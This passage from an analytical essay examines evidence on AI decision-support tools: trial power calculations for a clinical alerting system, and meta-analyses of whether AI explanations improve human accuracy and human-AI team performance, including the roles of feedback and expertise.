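A study would need about 146,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect, even ignoring that patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. With 72 errors avoided per 1,000 patients, failures would halve only if about one in seven of those errors would otherwise have led to treatment failure.

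Rare harms are even harder to measure. Only 31 of the patients analysed went to hospital or died, 14 with the tool and 17 without it. Finding one baby's heart defect may matter more than improving dozens of prescriptions for colds, but it barely changes an average and might not affect a 14-day outcome.

A better decision can make some outcome measures look worse. In the first study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients may have wanted the unnecessary medicine. If a tool stops clinicians from prescribing it, more patients may go elsewhere even though their care has improved.

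Older systems also had a smaller effect on clinical results than on the care patients received. According to *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing*, computerised advice raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8% across 122 studies. In the 30 trials that reported clinical results, the median increase in patients reaching treatment targets was 3%.

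### Separating the parts of the package

Both studies compared having no tool with a package that included the model's judgment that something was wrong, its reasons, its suggested action and the interruption itself. In the first study, the package also included coaching and longer visits (a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it). Like the anaesthesia studies, neither study had a prediction-only arm.

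Recording warnings without showing them to a control group could isolate the effect of seeing a warning, but only if both groups received the same coaching, which they did not in the first study. Researchers could instead hide a random selection of warnings from clinicians who normally see them. They would probably have to limit this to yellow warnings, because one control patient in the first study, a young adult with chest pain, died after the system had recorded several red warnings that it did not show.

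A trial could measure the effect of reasons by showing one group the colour and the suggested action, and another group the reason as well. Showing the first group only the colour would remove the advice along with the reason. Even the suggested action can reveal part of the reason. For example, "Add anaemia to the diagnosis" directs the clinician to the blood test without mentioning it.

In a third comparison, clinicians would have to either change the plan or write down why they had not. At present, they only have to acknowledge a red warning. Van de Velde and colleagues found, from only a few trials, that requiring a response made little or no difference to whether clinicians followed recommended practice. Another review found that successful systems required a reason for rejecting advice more often than unsuccessful ones did, but this is weaker evidence because the systems also differed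 in other ways.

A trial with all these arms could not realistically use recovery as its main outcome, because even a two-arm trial would need well over 100,000 patients. Instead, physicians could examine a sample of the patients, as in Kano, and judge whether each version of the tool led to better decisions.

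## What the pooled experiments show

Most of the experiments described so far were too small to detect a modest benefit from explanations. A meta-analysis can detect smaller effects because it combines the results of many experiments.

Experiments score performance in different ways, so a meta-analysis first converts each result to a standardised mean difference (SMD). This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If people average 74% with explanations and 71% without, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the SMD is 0.3. The pooled result is a weighted average,

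pooled SMD = Σ wᵢdᵢ / Σ wᵢ, with wᵢ = 1 / (vᵢ + τ²),

where dᵢ is the SMD in experiment i, vᵢ is its variance due to chance, and τ² is the variance of the true effect between experiments. Large experiments have a small vᵢ, so they count for more. Variation in the true effect is known as heterogeneity, and a statistic called I² estimates how much of the variation in results comes from it and not from chance. Averaging doesn't remove flaws in the experiments, so reviewers also rate each study's risk of bias, meaning the risk that its design or reporting distorted the result.

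### Two comparisons for explained AI

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. All the studies scored decisions as right or wrong and gave different participants different kinds of help. About 4,589 participants contributed to the comparison between AI support with explanations and no help, and 7,706 to the comparison between that support and a prediction alone.

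| Comparison | Pooled SMD (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Explained AI against no help | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Explained AI against prediction alone | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| – studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) |
| – studies with some concerns | 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.25) |
| – studies at high risk of bias | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) |
| – all except those at high risk | 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15) |

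(The interval for "some concerns" includes zero, but the article gives p = 0.02 for the same result, so at least one of these is wrong.)

An SMD of 0.52 means that the average person who sees an AI's prediction with an explanation does better than about 70% of people without help. An SMD of 0.09 means that the average person with explanations does better than about 54% of people who see only the prediction. If individual scores have a standard deviation of nine points, the two effects are 4.7 and 0.8 points of accuracy.

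Even the 0.8 points may be too high. The apparent benefit of explanations grew with the risk of bias (p = 0.02), and it was no longer significant once Haag removed the high-risk studies (p = 0.06). The usual problems were that articles did not explain how participants were assigned to groups and that researchers dropped participants after assigning them. Only four of the 33 studies were at high risk, so their large effects could also reflect unusual tasks. The comparison with no help showed no such pattern, with an SMD of 0.62 in low-risk studies and 0.37 in those with some concerns.

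The effect also varied between experiments. I² was 50% for explanations against predictions alone, and a rough calculation from the published interval suggests that the true effect has a standard deviation of about 0.2 between experiments. Explanations could therefore help by 0.4 in some settings or harm by 0.3 in others. But much of this variation came from five of the 68 comparisons. Without them, the average was 0.10 and I² fell to 15%. The heat maps that helped the Siemens factory workers had an SMD of roughly 1.0, which would be exceptionally large in this collection.

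The type of explanation did not account for the variation. The SMD was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for a group that combined counterfactual cases with if-then rules. These differences were not significant (p = 0.49).

The averages of 0.09 and 0.52 come from different sets of studies, so their ratio, 17%, is not a reliable estimate of how much of the benefit comes from explanations. According to the article's appendix, only six of the 27 articles compared explained AI with both alternatives. Seventeen had no unaided group, and four had no group that saw predictions alone. If the ten articles with an unaided group used tasks where a prediction was especially useful, the 17% would be too low for the other tasks. Haag's broader conclusion, that most of the gain comes from the AI and not from the explanation, is still very likely right.

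An earlier, smaller analysis had similar results. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found that explained AI improved performance, but found no effect of explanations compared with predictions alone. They had only nine articles, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as the one Haag found.

### How many people it would take

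Suppose an experiment compares two groups and uses the usual 5% threshold for significance. To have an 80% chance of detecting an SMD of *d*, each group needs about

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

independent participants. For an SMD of 0.52, that is 58 people per group. For 0.09 it is about 1,940, and for the 0.05 found in low-risk studies it is about 6,300.

Experiments with experts are much smaller than this. Spitzer and colleagues had 23 to 30 radiologists in each group, enough to reliably detect an SMD of about 0.8. A trial that divided 150 experts into two groups could reliably detect an SMD of 0.46. If the true effect were 0.09, that trial would have only about a 9% chance of a significant result, and its estimate would have to be at least 0.32, more than three times the true effect, to be significant. Small trials that report a benefit therefore tend to exaggerate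 it.

Each expert usually judges many cases, which makes the results more precise, but 75 experts who judge 50 cases each provide less information than 3,750 independent participants. Some experts are better than others, and adding cases doesn't average out those differences. In the following example, experts' true accuracy averages 80%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, all cases are equally hard, and explanations raise accuracy by 1 point.

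| Cases per person | Standard deviation of scores | SMD | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.2 points | 0.10 | 1,630 |
| 50 | 7.5 points | 0.13 | 890 |
| 200 | 5.7 points | 0.17 | 520 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 points | 0.20 | 390 |

More cases make each person's score less noisy, so the experiment needs fewer people, but never fewer than about 390 per group. The table also shows a weakness of the SMD. The same 1-point benefit counts as 0.10 in one experiment and 0.17 in another only because people in the second judged more cases.

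Testing each expert both with and without explanations removes most of the variation caused by differences in skill. If everyone in the example judged 200 cases each way, in random order, about 120 people would be enough to detect a 1-point benefit, provided that explanations helped everyone equally. If the benefit varied between people with a standard deviation of 3 points, about 190 would be needed. So a trial with 150 experts might just detect a 1-point benefit under ideal conditions, but each expert would have to judge 400 cases.

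In the study by Chanda and colleagues, 76 dermatologists each judged only 16 images under each condition. The study's standardised effect of 0.29 isn't comparable with Haag's average, which is about a third as large. The published figures imply that the 0.29 is the average change divided by the spread of individual changes, not by the spread of scores.

Online experiments with lay people can be much larger. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025) had 4,302 people classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal with no AI, with a prediction, or with a prediction and an explanation. They report that explanations improved performance. With about 1,430 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect an SMD of about 0.1, but recruiting that many radiologists for one trial would be close to impossible.

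### People with AI against the better of the two

An organisation that could automate a decision also needs to know whether a person with AI does better than either would alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people without it (standardised mean difference, SMD, 0.64; range 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (SMD −0.23; range −0.39 to −0.07).

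The oversight effect uses a different benchmark, which is always the model alone. By that standard, the average was positive but not significant, and it combined two opposite situations:

| | People with AI against people alone | People with AI against AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| All 370 results | +0.64 | +0.30 (−0.03 to 0.62) |
| AI better than people (249 results) | +0.74 | −0.53 (−0.74 to −0.32) |
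| People better than AI (121 results) | +0.40 | +2.20 (1.64 to 2.76) |

People who are better than a model will beat it even if they ignore its advice, so the 2.20 is weak evidence that the advice helped. The 0.40 is more informative because it means people gained from the advice of an AI that was worse than they were.

In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have scored higher by always following it. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either the people or the AI alone. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The bird identifiers also had more correct answers to contribute when the AI was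 wrong.

Explanations made no significant difference in this analysis. Compared with the better of the person or the model alone, the SMD was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without. This is weaker evidence than Haag's because it compares experiments with different tasks and models, whereas Haag compared groups within the same experiment.

In *AutoAnalysis*, a later analysis that covers generative AI, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and read the studies, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) and worse than the better of the two (−0.35), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison. This time, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002). The team calls this finding exploratory. They tested many features of the studies without correcting for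 the number of tests, and AI systems that give explanations may also give better answers.

Decisions may be more accurate if people don't see the AI's advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a method that combines human and AI judgments made independently. The method was more accurate than giving people AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse only in a hotel-review task, where people alone were barely better than chance. In data from expert dermatologists, adding explanations to the AI's advice did not improve accuracy, but combining independent judgments raised it by 3 points.

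### Explanations with feedback

People in these experiments usually had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical experiment had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only ten papers included feedback, which let participants learn the right answers as they went along.

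The table compares the performance of people working with AI to that of people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The brackets contain 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| AI without explanations | −0.14 (−0.40 to 0.10) | −0.02 (−0.41 to 0.28) |
| AI with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

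People given explanations but no feedback did worse than the better of the person or the model alone. People given both explanations and feedback tended to do better than that baseline, but the interval for the gain includes zero. The evidence is stronger for the difference between the two conditions, 0.60 (0 to 0.94), than for the gain.

A plausible reason for the pattern is that an explanation gives people something to connect with the model's mistakes. Suppose a fraud model often raises false alarms because a delivery address is new. An analyst who sees the model's reasons but never learns which orders were fraudulent can't discover this. An analyst who sees only the score and the outcome knows the model was wrong, but not what the false alarms had in common. An analyst who sees both the reasons and the outcomes could learn to discount scores that depend on a new address.

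None of the 74 papers randomised feedback, so the effect of feedback is still a hypothesis to test. The experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as using tasks people were better at. Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies one at a time and found the same pattern, but this can't rule out the combined effect of several differences or the effect of unrecorded ones. Only 24 results, from five papers, combined explanations with feedback. In one of those papers, by Alufaisan and colleagues, participants judged the COMPAS cases no more accurately with explanations than with predictions alone.

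A factorial experiment could test the idea by randomising both explanations and feedback. If the table's estimates are taken at face value, explanations add 0.32 with feedback and subtract 0.17 without it. An experiment would need only about 130 people in each of its four groups to detect a difference that large between the two effects. It should end with new cases and no feedback, to check whether people had learned something that lasts.

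Even if the hypothesis is right, many workplaces can't easily provide this kind of feedback. A judge never finds out how a detained defendant would have behaved, and a clinic may not hear from a patient again. Berger and colleagues caution that late or unreliable feedback hinders learning.

### From lay volunteers to experts

Most of the tasks in Haag's analysis, such as judging whether a mushroom is edible or a hotel review is fake, need no professional training. The appendix lists medical participants for only one of the 33 studies. The analysis includes few experts partly because Haag excluded experiments in which the same people worked with several kinds of help. Because experts are hard to recruit, researchers often use that design with them, as in the studies of fraud analysts and dermatologists.

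Explanations could help experts more than lay people, because experts are better able to recognise a bad reason, or less, because they are more likely to know already what a good one would point out. Experiments that tested both groups had mixed results. Heat maps helped lay people find faulty circuit boards almost as much as they helped factory workers, while written reasons for a skin diagnosis seemed to help lay people but not doctors. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, with an SMD of −0.23 for both experts and non-experts. That result concerns AI help in general, so it can't show whether explanations affect the two groups differently.

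There is little direct evidence from clinicians. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of about 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5% of the time, compared with 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction and 88.5% when a heat map was added. The 0.8-point gain from the heat map was not significant, but it is close to the gain expected from Haag's average. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies and found none that tested whether explanations influenced clinicians' decisions.

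Haag's average also covers only tasks with right-or-wrong answers. A doctor may have to decide which test to order next, and an explanation that points to a doubtful laboratory value could help with that even if it does not change the diagnosis. Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight, so it can rise without saving much money, as it did for the fraud analysts. Haag's average is a reasonable starting estimate for experts' yes-or-no decisions, but a weaker guide to the rest of their work.

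Pooling small trials with experts could produce a better estimate. If the true effect were 0.09 everywhere, reaching the required sample would take about 39 trials of 100 experts each, all comparing predictions with and without explanations. It would take more trials if the effect varied between professions.
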